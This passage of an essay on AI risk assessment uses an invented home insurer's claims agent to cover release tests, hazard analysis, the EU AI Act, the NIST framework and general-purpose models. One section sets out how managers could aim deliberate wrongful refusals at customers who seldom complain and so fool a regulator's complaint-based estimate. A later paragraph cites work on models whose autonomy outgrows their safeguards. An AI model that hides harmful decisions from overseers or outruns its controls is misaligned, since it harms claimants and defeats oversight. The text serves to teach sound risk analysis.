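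The insurer should decide what would stop the release before it sees any test results. In April 2025, OpenAI's staff had to weigh vague unease against good ratings, and they gave the ratings more weight. The insurer could set a clear condition, such as not releasing the claims agent if it refuses any of 600 valid claims drawn at random from past cases that experienced staff have checked. If the agent refuses none, the insurer can be 95% confident that its error rate on valid claims is below 0.5%, because an agent with a 0.5% error rate would pass only about 5% of the time (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05). An agent with a 3% error rate would almost never pass.

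Even an agent that wrongly refused only 0.1% of valid claims would fail this test about 45% of the time, so the insurer may prefer a larger sample that allows a few errors. The insurer also has to decide whether wrongly refusing 0.5% of valid claims is acceptable, since that would still mean 80 wrong refusals a month. The test provides little evidence about how the agent handles unusual claims, so after a flood the insurer should go back to human decisions until it has tested the agent on flood damage.

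### When the insurer wants valid claims refused

If the managers want the agent to refuse valid claims, the hazard is the same as before, because "the system closes a valid claim without paying it" doesn't mention intent. But there is no longer a specification error, because the software computes what the managers want. Khlaaf warns about this when she objects to judging safety by whether a system meets its makers' intent. She says safety engineering is concerned with harm to others, including harm that comes from the intent itself.

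Past frequencies become misleading, because the managers can adapt to whatever outsiders measure. A regulator who knows that one in eight wrongly refused customers complains might multiply complaints by eight to estimate the number of wrong refusals. But one in eight is an average. Suppose 12,000 of the customers with valid claims would complain about a wrong refusal 15% of the time, and the other 4,000, who may be old, ill or unsure of their rights, only 5% of the time. If errors are spread evenly over all 16,000, one in eight leads to a complaint. The managers can instead have the agent refuse 1,200 claims from the 4,000. This produces 60 complaints, the same number as before, so the regulator still estimates 480 wrong refusals. The other 1,140 customers lose their money without complaining.

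The managers now play the role of the imaginary adversary in Williams and Yampolskiy's guide. When the refusals were accidental, the insurer could expect the actual damage to stay far below the maximum. Now that the refusals are deliberate, the damage depends on how many the managers think they can get away with.

An analysis that these managers run themselves protects nobody. In their FMEA, a payment would count as a failure, and the best refusals would be those that are hard to detect. They would use the list of groups who seldom complain to choose targets, where an honest insurer would use it to plan audits. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) gives a careful procedure for finding misuse, but it doesn't cover this case well. Its definition of an adversary includes outside attackers, unintended users and intended users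 who act harmfully, but doesn't mention the organisation doing the analysis.

Someone else therefore has to do it, such as a regulator, an independent auditor or a consumer group. A regulator can use STPA by adding itself to the top of the control structure. It gives orders to the insurer, which instructs the agent. The weak point is that the only information the regulator gets back is a complaints figure compiled by the insurer. If the regulator drew a random sample of 200 of the insurer's refusals, it would find about 46 wrong ones, since 1,200 of 5,200 refusals are now wrong, however few customers had complained. It would have to choose the sample itself and check that no refusals were missing from the records. Protecting employees who report wrongdoing would also help, since they may know why the agent's instructions changed.

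### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, and two of its terms determine which risks they must consider. The "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose which may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Barrett and colleagues quote these definitions from the 2021 draft, and the final Act kept both terms.

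Suppose a software company sells the claims agent to insurers for "fair and fast settlement". An insurer that tells the agent to refuse valid claims is acting outside the intended purpose, but the software company should consider this misuse because greed is foreseeable. If the software company's brochure promises to "cut payouts by a fifth", that is evidence of the agent's intended purpose. A company that keeps a harmful purpose out of all its documents is harder to deal with, because the definition of intended purpose relies largely on what the provider has written.

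High-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The 2026 regulation that banned nudify applications also set these later dates, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk duties may not apply to the invented home insurer, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't name the settlement of home insurance claims.

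The main general guidance in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides the work into identifying risks in context, measuring them, deciding what to do about them, and assigning responsibility. The framework is voluntary, but Barrett and colleagues point out that insurers and courts may expect a company to have followed such guidance as part of taking due care. If so, whether a company followed it could matter in negligence cases like those against OpenAI.

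In their own recommendations to NIST, they advise teams to identify misuses at every major stage, from planning to retirement, and to review the list at least once a year. For each misuse, the team should ask whether someone could attack the application or use it to attack somebody else. They also recommend including security staff and specialists in product design, policy and ethics, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. The team can then forbid a use, restrict it or accept it with controls.

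### Models with no fixed application

All these methods need an application to analyse. A general-purpose model has no fixed application, so its developer can't list every loss in advance.

Khlaaf accepts that assessing a general model for everything it might do is unmanageable, so she proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for vehicles in general. This approach works well for the claims agent because the insurer knows what the agent is for, which claims it handles and what it can do, even if the model's developer has never heard of the insurer.

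But separate assessments can miss a fault that many applications share. If the same model made the same errors at 50 insurers of the same size, there would be 21,000 unseen wrong refusals a month, and each insurer would know only about its own complaints. Barrett and colleagues warn about such correlated failures and want developers to assess a general model before they know all its uses, partly because faults are cheaper to fix early. The developer can test for errors that would matter in many applications, and the insurer can then look for those that depend on its own customers and instructions.

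An assessment also goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, covers a closely related hazard, in which a model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards were set up for. The paper derives the constraint that the system must detect this mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For the insurer, this means repeating the 600-claim test whenever the model changes, even if the new version is better in general.

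Public chatbots are the hardest applications to analyse because users choose the purpose as they use them. But the provider can see roughly what people do with the product and analyse the most common and most dangerous uses. Once the provider notices a common use, such as asking ChatGPT for personal advice, it can analyse that use as an application, whether or not it planned it.
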